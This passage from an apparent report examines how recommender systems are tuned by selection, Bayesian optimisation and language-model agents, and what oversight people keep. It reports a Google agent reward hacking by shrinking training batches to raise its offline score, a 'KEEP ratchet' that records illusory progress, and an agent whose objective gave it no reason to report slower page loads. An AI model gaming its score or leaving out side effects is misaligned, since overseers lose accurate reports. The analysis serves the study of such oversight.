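An outer selection process isn't always necessary. Without one, Q-learning, a common learning method, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions carefully to get this result.

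### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. On each visit, the recommender puts one type of article at the top. Two numbers then change for that type of user:

loyalty → loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article

interest in the top article → interest + 0.003

The simulation then rescales the interests, so when interest in one subject grows, interest in the others shrinks. More loyal types visit more often. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article the user will click. The researchers ran 20 recommenders at a time, with and without a selection step that copied the most accurate ones every ten visits. They repeated the experiment 20 times.

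With selection, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they had started. After a few hundred visits, the audience typically had only one type of user.

More accurate recommenders might change their users more, whatever made them accurate, so the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders that had gone through selection changed their users more than those that had not. Below 60%, they changed them less, perhaps because only fairly good recommenders can benefit from a more predictable audience.

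The simulation shows that selection for accuracy can speed up and enlarge changes in people's interests. This result held only when the audience started out mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests. The simulation can't show that real feeds change people's interests, because that effect is built into its rules.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A recommender would therefore serve a different group of users at each step. If it makes its users more predictable, the next recommender to serve them benefits, so the change no longer helps the first one outperform its rivals.

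In the simple game, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection. The main exception was groups of ten programs with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed on the news site. With selection in place, it made no noticeable difference to how fast or how far the users changed, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think swapping is unsuitable there because the groups of users become less alike, so a recommender that suits one group may suit the next one badly.

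A company could do something similar by reassigning users to versions every day. No version would then keep the users it had changed, but the test would also miss slow benefits. Facebook's year-long notification test revealed such a benefit only because the same people stayed in the same group throughout. Any test long enough to detect slow benefits can also reward a version for changing its users.

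### Does human A/B testing select in the same way?

A launch test is much like this kind of selection. The company assigns each version a fixed group of users for weeks, measures those users after they have had time to change, and launches the winning version to everyone. Unwanted habits can also raise retention, so a team can launch a habit-forming version in good faith.

But the outcome depends on how success is measured. On the simulated news site, recommenders succeeded by predicting clicks accurately, so losing unpredictable users helped them. A company that counts daily users would reject a version that drove most of its audience away. Selecting for retention should instead favour versions that strengthen habits or steer people towards interests that bring them back.

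Other simulations suggest that a recommender can score higher by changing its users' preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh's *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) shows that a standard Q-learning recommender can learn to change simulated users' preferences for media content. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender that scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users had after it influenced them, but −0.08 when judged by their original preferences. The inner loop could learn such strategies by itself in systems that count later rewards, such as YouTube's Learned Ranking Function. But these simulations show only what a recommender could learn if people's preferences were as easy to change as the researchers assumed.

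Shared training data may add to the problem. When a new version discovers that people like a certain video, the old version's model can learn this from the shared log, so the test misses part of the gain. But if the new version strengthens its users' habits, those users stay in its group and the test counts the whole gain. A test with pooled data would therefore undervalue learning about users compared with changing them. This follows from how such tests work, but none of these studies measured it.

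Human selection is probably also much weaker than selection in population-based training. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and frequent selection to get programs to cooperate, whereas a launch test usually compares a few versions over weeks. At one to ten experiments a week, people at YouTube could run roughly 50 to 500 a year, and automated experiments could add more. Population-based training also copies a model's learned parameters directly, but people mostly choose weights, objectives and designs. The model then retrains on new data, so a chance quirk in the winning model may not survive.

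Noise also weakens selection but doesn't stop it. Suppose half of an app's users open it on a given day, and the company tests two versions at a time on five million users each. In every test, one version raises daily use by 0.05% through habit, while the versions' other differences move daily use by about 0.1% in either direction. If the company always launches the version that does better in the test, it launches the habit-forming one about 66% of the time. Over 100 tests, that is about 66 launches, compared with 50 if it chose at random. If the effects add up, the 16 extra launches raise daily use by 0.8%.

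Unlike population-based training, people can refuse a launch. YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos even though watch time fell at first. But reviewers can object only to problems they notice, and in this example a test would need about 64 million users per group to detect the habit effect reliably. Even then, reviewers would see only that daily use had risen.

Measuring changes in preferences directly would give reviewers more evidence. When Carroll and colleagues penalised their simulated recommender for shifting users' preferences, its score fell from 7.49 to 5.28 when judged by the influenced preferences, but rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when judged by the original ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total over time. Both limits compare the person's expected preferences with those they would have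 developed under a baseline system. A platform would have to estimate preferences that nobody can observe, and the result would depend on the baseline. A ranking could have little influence compared with last year's version but a large influence compared with a chronological feed.

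## Searching for weights automatically: LinkedIn, Facebook and HyperZero

In most of the cases so far, people proposed new weights and then tested whether they were better. Several platforms now let software propose the weights, within goals and limits that people set.

LinkedIn needed an automatic search because good weights soon went out of date. KDnuggets' *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking* (2020) explains that a trending article may attract only clicks, while an article from a close connection may start a conversation. The weight on clicks therefore sets the balance between reading and taking part. According to Gupta and Ouyang's *Rise of the Machines* (2020), a talk about LinkedIn's notifications, the best weights change whenever the company adds a type of content or updates a model. Engineers used to run a new round of A/B tests after each such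 change.

The task is to

maximise M(w), subject to G_1(w) ≥ c_1, G_2(w) ≥ c_2, …

Here w is the list of weights, M is the metric to raise, and each G is another metric with a floor c. Nobody has a formula for M or G, so a team has to run a live test to measure them for a given set of weights, which takes days and gives noisy results. Five possible values for each of ten weights make almost ten million combinations, so a team can test only a tiny fraction. Facebook (2018) reported that manual tuning could handle no more than a couple of settings at once, while Bayesian optimisation routinely handled up to 20.

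### How the program picks the next test

Bayesian optimisation starts by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any weight, tested or not, the model gives a best guess of the metric and a measure of how uncertain that guess is. It assumes that a small change in a weight has a small effect, so each test also provides information about nearby weights. In a common version, the correlation between the effects of two weights w and w′ is

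correlation = exp(−(w − w′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how far the information spreads. If ℓ = 2, weights one unit apart have a correlation of 0.88, and weights three units apart have a correlation of 0.32.

A second formula scores each candidate by how much a test of it would be expected to improve on the best result so far:

expected improvement = (μ − best) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − best) / σ

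Here μ is the model's predicted value and σ is the uncertainty of that prediction. Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the height of the standard bell curve. A candidate can score well because its predicted value is high or because it is very uncertain.

Suppose a team is tuning the weight on comments, using whole numbers from 0 to 10. The current weight is 1. Tests show that a weight of 4 raises sessions by 0.20% and a weight of 7 raises them by 0.30%. With ℓ = 2, a typical effect size of 0.4 percentage points before any testing, and results treated as exact, the model gives:

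| Candidate weight | Best guess | Uncertainty | Expected improvement on +0.30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.05% | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 6 | +0.31% | 0.13 | 0.053 |
| 8 | +0.25% | 0.18 | 0.046 |
| 9 | +0.16% | 0.31 | 0.067 |
| 10 | +0.09% | 0.38 | 0.066 |

The model predicts the best result at a weight of 6, but 6 lies between two tested values, so its result is unlikely to differ much from the prediction. The program tests 9 instead, then refits the model with this fourth result. If sessions rose by only 0.10%, the expected improvement at 10 drops from 0.066 to 0.002, even though 10 is untested, and 6 becomes the next choice. This repeats until no candidate has a large expected improvement or time runs out.

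To respect the limits, the program fits a separate model to each restricted metric and multiplies each candidate's expected improvement by the probability that it stays within every limit. If 9 had a 60% chance of staying within them all and 6 had a 95% chance, their scores would be 0.040 and 0.050, so the program would test 6 first.

### LinkedIn's 36-hour search

acolyer (2018), in *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems*, summarises a paper in which Agarwal and colleagues described LinkedIn's system. The feed's value model combined three predictions:

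score = p_viral + x_1 · p_engaged + x_2 · p_job

A viral action is a like, comment or share. The other two terms predict whether the member will be active on the feed and whether they will apply for a recommended job. Only the ratios between weights matter, so LinkedIn could fix the first weight at 1 and search for the other two. The program had to raise viral actions without lowering either of the other metrics by more than 1%.

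LinkedIn chose weights by Thompson sampling, an alternative to expected improvement. The program draws a random curve from the many that fit the data and finds the weights where that curve peaks. Over many draws, the share that pick a given set of weights roughly matches the model's probability that those weights are the best. Promising weights therefore get more traffic, while some still goes to weights whose performance is uncertain.

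Every hour the program updated the model with members' latest actions. When a member opened the feed, the system used their ID to pick a set of weights, so refreshing the page didn't reshuffle the posts. The program also tried some weights at random to avoid settling too early. In one example, the program seemed to be converging after 15 rounds, but then another random sample revealed a new peak. By round 30 the two earlier peaks had disappeared.

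LinkedIn compared weights that the program found in 36 hours with the best that engineers had found in seven days of manual tuning. The company reported that the program's weights gave better trade-offs between the metrics, and said it had "completely eliminated" manual tuning. LinkedIn valued viral actions as a proxy, because they led to more sessions and revenue later. A 36-hour search is too short to show whether that relationship still holds for the weights it finds.

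LinkedIn later used the same software for advertisements, notifications and suggested connections. For notifications, the software searched for the score a message must reach before the app shows it. It tried to maximise sessions while keeping clicks above a minimum and the number of messages below a maximum. People still set both limits, choosing them to allow a small drop, although Gupta and Ouyang describe this as removing the human from the loop.

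### Facebook's noisy tests and biased simulator

The worked example treated test results as exact. In live ranking tests, the measurement error can be as large as the effect, so the best result so far may be best only by chance. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) dealt with this at Facebook in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*. Their program draws many plausible sets of true values for the past tests, calculates the expected improvement for each set and averages the results. In simulations, a common shortcut that ignored part of the noise tended to propose clusters of similar settings and explore too little.

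Facebook tried the method on a live ranking system, using it to tune settings that control which posts reach the ranking model rather than value-model weights. It first tested 31 configurations of six settings, spread across the possible range. There was a strong tradeoff between the metric to raise and the metric to protect. The program then generated three more configurations, and one stayed within the limit and beat both the existing system and all 31 earlier configurations. The published results are scaled to the largest effect, so they don't show how big the gain was for users.

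Facebook also wanted to tune News Feed's value model, for instance to maximise meaningful interactions while keeping other metrics within limits. A simulator could easily try thousands of weights by replaying past sessions under new weights and adding up the predicted comments, likes and other actions for the posts that would have appeared. However, *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) found that simulators generally exaggerated effects, and that the errors grew as the new weights moved further from the current ones.

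The likely reason is that people have limited time and attention. If a feed contains twice as many posts that a person might comment on, the simulator predicts roughly twice as many comments, but the person may not have time to write them.

The simulated results were still correlated with the live ones, so Letham and Bakshy fitted one model to both to estimate the simulator's bias from a small number of live tests. Their summary, *Combining online and offline tests to improve News Feed ranking* (2019), reports that the method could tune up to 20 settings jointly with as few as 40 live tests.

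### HyperZero: from weeks to days

Six years later, tuning a value model at Meta could still take two or three weeks, because teams relied on daily metrics. *HyperZero* (Cai, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that aims to do it in two or three days. When a company launches a new interface, for example, it may suddenly need to promote longer videos, and people get a poorly ranked feed until someone finds suitable weights. The researchers attribute about half of the improvement in modern recommenders to refining the formula that combines predictions, but don't show how they got that figure.

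HyperZero updates its estimates every hour. Raw hourly numbers are almost useless for this, because people watch far more in the evening than before dawn. The system therefore compares each test group with a control group in the same hour:

relative gain = metric with the new weights / metric with the current weights − 1

Suppose two groups of equal size watch 1.02 million and 1.00 million videos at 4 a.m., then 5.10 million and 5.00 million at 8 p.m. Both counts are five times higher in the evening, but the first group watches 2% more than the second at both hours. HyperZero averages these hourly percentage gains, giving more weight to hours with more users. In a simulation, a version that used the raw metrics learned nothing.

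The search typically starts with about 100 sets of weights. Each hour, the program draws a plausible value for every metric under each set, discards the sets that break a limit in that draw, and picks the best of the rest. It repeats this several times to fill the test slots. A set that wins several draws gets several slots and therefore more users. The program also uses a Gaussian process to propose new sets. In a three-day live test, adding these proposals doubled the gain.

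Results can arrive hours late, so the program starts the next round without waiting for them. A delay of more than six rounds barely changed how fast a three-day search converged.

In the main live test, HyperZero tuned four value-model weights to raise the number of items people viewed. The best set it found raised views by 1.2%, compared with 0.8% for BoTorch, a widely used Bayesian optimiser run inside the same system. The lower confidence bounds were 0.7% and 0.5%, so the ranges overlap and the test is weak evidence that HyperZero's search method is better than BoTorch's. The 1.2% is also the highest of many noisy estimates, so the winner's curse probably inflates it.

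The live comparison had no limits on other metrics. The researchers' example of a realistic goal is to maximise views while letting watch time fall by no more than 0.1% and keeping posts from unfollowed accounts below 10% of the feed. Without the first limit, a program could raise views just by showing shorter videos. HyperZero stayed within a limit in a simulation with two weights, where it also gained 5.0%, against about 2.1% for another Bayesian optimiser. That optimiser couldn't enforce limits directly, so the comparison favoured HyperZero.

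### Aiming a fast search at a slower outcome

Hourly results can also favor the wrong weights. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) reports a Meta test in which the best of three versions on the first day was no longer the best a week later. It also found that relative gains varied with the time of day in one of Meta's recommenders, so dividing by a control group's results doesn't fully solve HyperZero's problem. Weights tested mostly at night could look better or worse than they are. Adding a 24-hour cycle to the statistical model improved its fit for 12 of 14 engagement metrics.

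Their method runs two experiments side by side. In the slow one, users stay on a fixed range of settings for about two weeks. In the fast one, the program tries new settings every few days or hours. A joint model learns from the slow experiment how early results relate to later ones, then predicts the later results of settings that had only a short trial.

Four rounds of testing now take as long as one used to, and the approach has saved more than 60% of the time and experimental resources. Meta credits it with more than 30 major launches a year. One application to retrieval, the stage that gathers candidate posts, improved ranking while saving over two megawatts of computing capacity.

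"Long-term" still means weeks here, while Facebook's notification experiment needed a year. The fast experiment randomly reassigns users in every round, which spreads the after-effects of earlier settings evenly across the new ones. This keeps the comparison fair, but it means that only the slow experiment can reveal effects that build up in the same person.

### Fewer occasions for judgement

When engineers tune by hand, each round gives them a reason to check the results and ask whether their goals are still right. Feng and colleagues say that when trials last several days, people often review the next batch and reconsider the goals as they do so. Trials shorter than a day run without human involvement. According to Letham and colleagues, teams at Facebook often preferred to choose the final configuration themselves because the choice could have lasting effects.

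A program protects a metric only if someone has set a limit on it. Feng and colleagues report that new users of Meta's system often forget to set these limits. If an engineer optimizes only for video quality, the system may upload every video at high quality, even over connections too slow to handle it. A person tuning by hand would probably notice the failed uploads. Engineers can't set a limit on harm that no metric records, such as the change in what publishers wrote after Facebook's 2018 re-weighting.

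When two metrics conflict, the best permitted weights usually lie right at the limit, as Facebook's three proposals nearly did. A program allowed to reduce job applications by 1% will therefore tend to reduce them by the full 1% if that increases likes. If a company reruns the search after every model update and measures the limit against the latest version each time, ten reruns could reduce applications by almost 10%. Measuring against a fixed holdout group would prevent this.

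On the other hand, automatic search requires a team to state its trade-offs in numbers, which colleagues can then examine and dispute. Meta's engineers say the fitted models have helped them understand better how metrics conflict. The models also steer tests away from weights that are likely to do badly, so fewer users get a poor feed during the search.

### Different weights for different people

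All of these searches look for one set of weights for everyone, which may be a compromise between groups with different needs. Gupta and Ouyang suggested running separate searches for daily and weekly LinkedIn users. Each search would then have fewer users, so its estimates would be noisier. With ten equal groups, they would be about three times as noisy. Pinterest's model avoids this by learning from individual requests which weights suit which circumstances.

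Feng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has yet to outperform Bayesian optimisation for tuning, partly because it often needs thousands or millions of trials. That is a serious obstacle if each trial is an A/B test, but much less of one if the software can learn from every request, as at Pinterest, or from every viewing session, as at YouTube. YouTube's learned formula also beat its tuned predecessor in live tests, which counts against the general claim. But YouTube had replaced the whole formula, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better at finding weights for a fixed one.

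### Where good candidates come from

In *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, David Rohde criticises the industry's reliance on loose proxies and blames part of the problem on A/B tests. A test reduces millions of detailed user histories to one average per group, which leaves out details that might suggest what to test next, such as who responded to which recommendation.

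Bayesian optimisation is a partial answer, because it uses each result to help choose the next weights to try. It also works with live metrics instead of offline proxies. Rohde concedes that optimising directly on live traffic has some merit, but considers it a variant of A/B testing, with the drawback that it exposes users to the bad attempts.

Rohde would prefer to predict the reward from each possible recommendation and choose the one with the highest, but even a simple version of this needs a huge amount of data. With 1,000 user interests and 1,000 items, suppose users click the best item for their interest 0.9% of the time and the others 0.1%. Measuring that difference to within a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 showings of each item for each interest, or ten billion in all, unless a model can share information across items and interests. Rewards such as long-term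 satisfaction are even harder to predict because they don't result from any single recommendation.

Searching over weights needs so few tests because people have already chosen the predictions, the formula and the range of each weight, leaving perhaps 20 numbers to find. The search can't reveal that the formula lacks a prediction of regret, or that a different formula, such as one with Li and Gao's gate, would work better. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of standard automated tuning and uses language-model agents to propose settings for Google Discover.

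## Language-model agents that run both loops

Bayesian optimisation looks for better numbers within a formula that people have written, whereas a language-model agent can change the formula. The agent is a program that uses a large language model to read past results, write code, start training jobs and decide what to try next. In 2026, Google, Meta, Pinterest, Kuaishou and NetEase reported using such agents to change recommenders that serve real users.

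### Two agents and a shared journal

At YouTube, Wang and colleagues divide the work between two agents, both based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, schedule training on the latest user data and score the results. The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, tests the best few on live traffic, collects their results and ends the tests of any that have dropped out of the top group.

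Both agents work from an experiment journal, which lists every configuration tried, with its offline score and any live results. The prompt includes about a hundred past trials, so the offline agent can avoid the kinds of changes that looked good offline but failed with users. In a comparison of 70 ideas per run, agents that saw the full history reached a much lower training loss than agents that saw none. Wang and colleagues also call it critical to tell the model that it is an expert engineer, but the intervals with and without that instruction overlap widely.

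The offline agent works in one of three roles, covering the training algorithm, the network architecture and the reward. An agent that saw the whole codebase at once began to make things up. In each role, the agent changes about ten lines of a thousand-line model definition, roughly what a human engineer would change. Without further instructions, it tended to propose timid changes, such as a learning rate of 0.1 followed by one of 0.11, so the prompt calls for a set number of more inventive proposals.

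The online agent's prompt lists the north-star metrics in order of importance and sets guardrails, such as keeping another metric from rising by more than 1%. The language model has to follow these written instructions when it ranks candidates, whereas a Bayesian optimiser builds such limits into its calculations. Wang and colleagues don't report how often their agent chose candidates that went over a limit.

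### How the agent judges a new reward

Since training loss favours whichever reward is easiest to predict, the agent needs another yardstick to compare rewards. It first queries the user logs for promising signals, for instance to check whether videos that people share also get more watch time. It then writes a reward, trains a model on it and measures how closely the model's predictions match a chosen behaviour. One such measure is the correlation with long watches, and others use retention or repeat viewing. With invented numbers:

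| Reward | Training loss | Correlation with long watches |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Clicks and satisfaction | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The first reward does better than the second on the loss but worse on the yardstick. But the yardstick is itself a proxy, so a reward that promoted long videos people later regretted watching could also score well on it.

The agent's most notable discovery multiplied the existing reward by a new factor:

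new reward = f × (A + B) × C

A, B and C are the old terms, and f reflects whether the person is actively engaging with the site. Google hasn't disclosed the signal behind f. For example, if f fell to 0.5 when a viewer seemed to have stopped paying attention, ten inattentive minutes would earn the same reward as five attentive ones.

Wang and colleagues write that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success". At YouTube, people made such decisions when they replaced clicks with watch time and later added survey ratings. People still choose the evaluation measures and the north-star metrics, but an agent can now write the target that the model learns.

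### Results on live users

The table shows how some of the agents' changes affected two metrics, one for all of YouTube and one for the page where the model runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The last row comes from a different page than the others.

| Change | All of YouTube | The page itself |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm (RMSprop) | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Gated network architecture | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
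| Refinement of that architecture | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| New settings for an existing reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| "Wide & Deep" architecture | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of people's launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the page's own metric. The agents also made training eight times faster without a significant loss on either metric. They found the new reward settings in two weeks by tuning four numbers using only live results, after people had failed at this for months.

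The agents run about 100 experiments a week without taking up engineering time. People run one to ten. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, not counting the computers that train the recommenders.

This supports the argument that limited human attention had been holding the system back. The largest gain came from Wide & Deep, a design that Google researchers had published in 2016. YouTube's engineers had also left the training algorithm unchanged because tuning it took a lot of resources. Agents can keep revisiting such neglected choices, and they write down a reason for each proposal, which leaves a fuller record than an engineer's hunch.

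A wider search also finds more changes that look good only by chance. If the agents ran 2,600 live tests of useless changes over six months, one or two would match the new reward's YouTube-wide gain by chance, though probably none would match its gain on the page itself. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the weekly experiments use live traffic or whether they retested the winning changes on new users.

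In this system, people still give the offline agent an initial research idea and review the live results at the end.

### How much authority people keep

AgenticRecTune uses language-model agents to adjust the weights in Google Discover's value model, along with settings used before and after ranking. One agent proposes values, a second rejects weak or invalid proposals, and a third prepares the A/B test. Wu and colleagues claim that the system needs no human effort, but they also say that a person must review each test before it starts.

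The new value-model weights raised Discover's two engagement metrics by 0.62% and 0.19%. Wu and colleagues call the gains significant but give no confidence intervals. Two other agents summarise past tests, add lessons to the instructions and narrow the range of values that later proposals may use. People approve each test, but software increasingly determines which options they see, and a misleading early result could rule out good values before anyone considers them.

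Meta has given an agent more freedom. Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe one that reconfigures a live recommender every three days. In its first use, the agent decided how many candidates each retrieval source could contribute to a video feed. The language model proposes an allocation, and a numerical optimiser then finds

the allocation closest to the proposal, subject to cost ≤ budget

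Suppose the limit is 100 candidates and the agent proposes 50, 40 and 30 from three sources, 20 too many. If every candidate counts equally toward the limit, the optimiser finds the closest allocation within it by removing 6.7 from each source, leaving 43.3, 33.3 and 23.3. This keeps any proposal within the limit, but the optimiser checks nothing else, so it would pass an allocation that met the limit and made the feed worse.

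The agent's first allocation slightly raised watch time. Its second moved too much of the budget at once and had no measurable effect. After several more cycles, it found an allocation that raised viewing sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra cost. A version with separate allocations for different types of users raised sessions by 0.23% among new users with little history. On another service, the agent cut computing costs by millions of dollars a year without significantly changing engagement.

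CORAL's memory covers only three cycles, or nine days, so it could not have learned from an effect like the one in Facebook's notification test, which took a year to reverse. When the agent has no A/B result, it compares the days before a change with the days after. Two consecutive three-day periods never cover the same days of the week, so a weekend could look like an effect of the change. People supervise the system for now, but Azhar and colleagues expect automatic checks to gradually replace them.

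At NetEase, people decide what reaches users. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes agents that improve the feeds of DASHEN, a gaming community app. Agents with different specialities propose and criticise ideas, then write the code. Conventional software runs the experiments and rejects any candidate that breaks a limit on a protected metric, however high its main score. Engineers choose which of the remaining candidates get a live test, and people in a launch review decide which go to everyone. The system completed 1,586 offline evaluations, and NetEase documented nine launches with positive live results.

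| System | What agents change | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Training algorithm, architecture and reward | The initial idea and the final review |
| AgenticRecTune | Value-model weights and related settings | Whether each live test may start |
| CORAL | How the live system divides its resources | The objective, the budget and when to step in |
| AutoLR | Model code | Which candidates get live tests and which launch |

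### The KEEP ratchet

AutoLR's software does control one important thing, the baseline for the next experiment. If a candidate breaks no limits and

candidate's score − baseline's score ≥ threshold

then the system labels it KEEP and builds all later experiments on it. Training involves chance, so two runs of the same model get slightly different scores, and a useless change can pass.

Suppose the system tries 100 changes that have no effect. The threshold is 0.001, and chance differences between runs have a standard deviation of 0.0006. About five changes will pass, with an average recorded gain of 0.00125, so the log will show total progress of about 0.006 although the model is no better. A slightly harmful change, with a true effect of −0.0003, still has a 1.5% chance of passing. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet", because each lucky result becomes part of the baseline and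 the recorded score only goes up. If a system also reuses the lucky score instead of measuring the baseline again, it may reject real improvements that fail to beat that score.

AutoLR labelled 3.8% of evaluations KEEP on one feed and 5.0% on the other. It could raise its threshold to match measured noise, but NetEase had left this option off, so a single run could change the baseline. Zhang and colleagues have too few repeat runs to tell how many of the KEEP results were real improvements. They recommend repeating a promising run before changing the baseline, and leaving the baseline alone if nobody has measured the noise. People control AutoLR's live tests and launches, so the immediate effect of a mistaken KEEP is wasted experiments.

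The same thing can happen in other systems. *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that adopts an ordinary change as the new baseline if it raises the validation score by any amount. In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) used a language model to evolve training objectives for hotel search. When they scored the winners again on data the evolutionary search hadn't used, almost all of the apparent gains were noise.

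*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a partial remedy at Meta, where an agent improves the model for ranking search suggestions. In each round the agent trains about seven candidates alongside an unchanged copy of the baseline and keeps those that beat the copy by at least 0.0005. That margin is the average difference between past runs of unchanged models. If those differences follow a bell curve, a useless change would still pass about 21% of the time. If the copy scores low by chance, several useless candidates could also pass at once.

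The agent kept 325 of 1,097 candidates in 31 days, or about 30%, a rate high enough that many of the accepted changes may have been useless. But enough of them helped to produce a better model: the total offline gain was 0.0224, about 45 times the margin, and the final model raised search volume by 0.23% in a live test, give or take 0.15 points. Li and colleagues treat the 325 acceptances as decisions about where to search next, and rely on the live test to show whether the final model is better.

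### What a reviewer can catch

A person who reviewed 100 experiments in a 40-hour week would have 24 minutes for each. At the pace when people run the experiments, the same reviewer would have between four and 40 hours for each. Reviewers can save time by looking only at the changes that agents propose to launch, but then they see only the successful experiments.

People have caught some serious problems with these agents. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google agent that raised its offline score by cutting the training batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000. The model learns by picking the right item out of those in its batch, so a smaller batch makes the task easier without improving the recommendations. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. A person noticed and reversed the change.

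At Meta, an early version of the search agent got credit for predicting obvious clicks, such as those of people heading straight for a particular result. Its offline gains didn't reliably carry over to live users, so engineers replaced the objective. The improved model that Meta later tested also made the page appear more slowly, which the agent had no reason to report because its objective didn't include speed.

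In each case, people used knowledge that the score left out: how batches work, what the clicks meant, or that speed mattered. These examples can't show how often reviewers miss such things.

Live metrics are a weaker safeguard when there are many tests. If a team runs 100 experiments a week, each reporting ten side metrics, and none of the changes has any real effect, the results will show about 25 apparently significant harms a week. A small real harm would look like these false alarms.

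Reviewers can achieve more by turning a problem they find into a permanent check. *Weight Coding* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest agent that edits a trained model's parameters directly. A diagnostic edit that made items look alike to the model raised its test score from 0.626 to 0.639, because the evaluator counted ties in the model's favour. The engineers added a second evaluation that counts ties against the model, which they can run on every later candidate.

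### More tests against the same proxy

Whether more testing makes a badly chosen goal worse depends on how the proxy relates to the outcome that matters. Suppose a team launches the candidate with the highest proxy score, and that gains on both measures follow bell curves centred on zero. In standard deviations, the expected gains are:

| | Best of 5 candidates | Best of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
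| Gain on the proxy | 1.16 | 2.51 |
| True gain if the correlation is 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| True gain if the correlation is −0.1 | −0.12 | −0.25 |

If the proxy has a weak positive correlation with the real goal, the wider search more than doubles the true gain, although the proxy also overstates progress by more. If the correlation is slightly negative, the wider search doubles the harm.

A wider search is also more likely to include a candidate that exploits a flaw in the proxy. If one candidate in 200 does so, the chance of including at least one is 2.5% with five candidates, 39% with 100, and 99.6% with the 1,097 that Meta's agent tried. Such a candidate may well get the top score, as the smaller batch did in Google's experiment. The wider the search, the more important it is to check the winner with a measure the agent wasn't optimizing.

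More live tests also give a company more evidence about its proxies. YouTube's journal puts offline and live results side by side, so the agents can learn which kinds of offline gain don't improve live results. But they can't learn from it that the north-star metric itself is wrong. If a habit-forming change raises that metric, the journal will record a success, and running about 5,200 experiments a year would give the agents many more chances to find such changes.

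### Will engineers set the goals?

Wang and colleagues expect engineers to spend their time on guardrails, ethical constraints and the system's long-term direction. Li and colleagues similarly describe a move from carrying out experiments to being a "research director". This has already partly happened at NetEase, where engineers define the objectives, the protected metrics and the code that agents may change, while AutoLR does most of the routine work on two feeds.

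Engineers also still supply ideas. In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours to improve each of six recommenders on offline data. The agents raised scores by an average of 16.1%, mostly by tuning settings, changing how the models trained and combining several models. When the researchers supplied ideas from human experts or recent papers, the agents did 13.35% better than with their own ideas. Pan and colleagues' agent ran 41 experiments in about two days and produced a model that raised user satisfaction by 3.77% in a live test. The agent then ran out of good ideas and began to retry some that had failed.

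This limit may not last, because newer models have surpassed the ones Tian and colleagues tested. Meta's search agent has already found useful designs in the research literature that its team had never tried.

The agent's results depend on the goal it is given. In Pinterest's live tests, Hou and colleagues first asked the agent for better predictions across all types of engagement. Saves from the edited source of image results changed by −3.9% to +1.0%, while long clicks rose by 37–97%. They then asked the agent to favour saves and limit clicks and products. Saves rose by 8–11% and long clicks fell by 15–25%, although the agent was adjusting the same 2,128 numbers as in one of the earlier versions. These figures cover only one source of results, and some of its gains came from engagement that other sources lost.

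People often find out that a goal is wrong by seeing what happens when a system pursues it. Meta's engineers corrected the search agent's objective only after its offline gains failed to carry over to live users. An engineer who sets goals and reads summaries, but doesn't work through individual experiments, will have fewer chances to notice such a mistake.

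## Rules and proposals for opening the outer loop

To judge Facebook's 2020 decision to choose the weaker demotion of "bad for the world" posts, an outsider would have needed the ranking weights to see how strong the demotion was, the test results to see its effect on sessions, and the team's targets to see why that effect mattered so much. Outsiders learned about the tests only because employees talked to reporters.

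The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators and approved researchers some ways to request information about the outer loop. Minnesota requires platforms to publish some of their test results.

### What the Digital Services Act reaches

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Its strictest duties fall on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first two columns below follow a summary by Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen. The other columns give this report's interpretation of how far each duty extends.

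| Article | Duty | Weights | Test results | Team targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the recommender's main parameters in plain language | Not as numbers, in practice | No | No |
| 38 | Offer at least one feed not based on profiling | No | No | No |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from recommender design | Indirectly | Only if the assessment uses them | Only if the assessment uses them |
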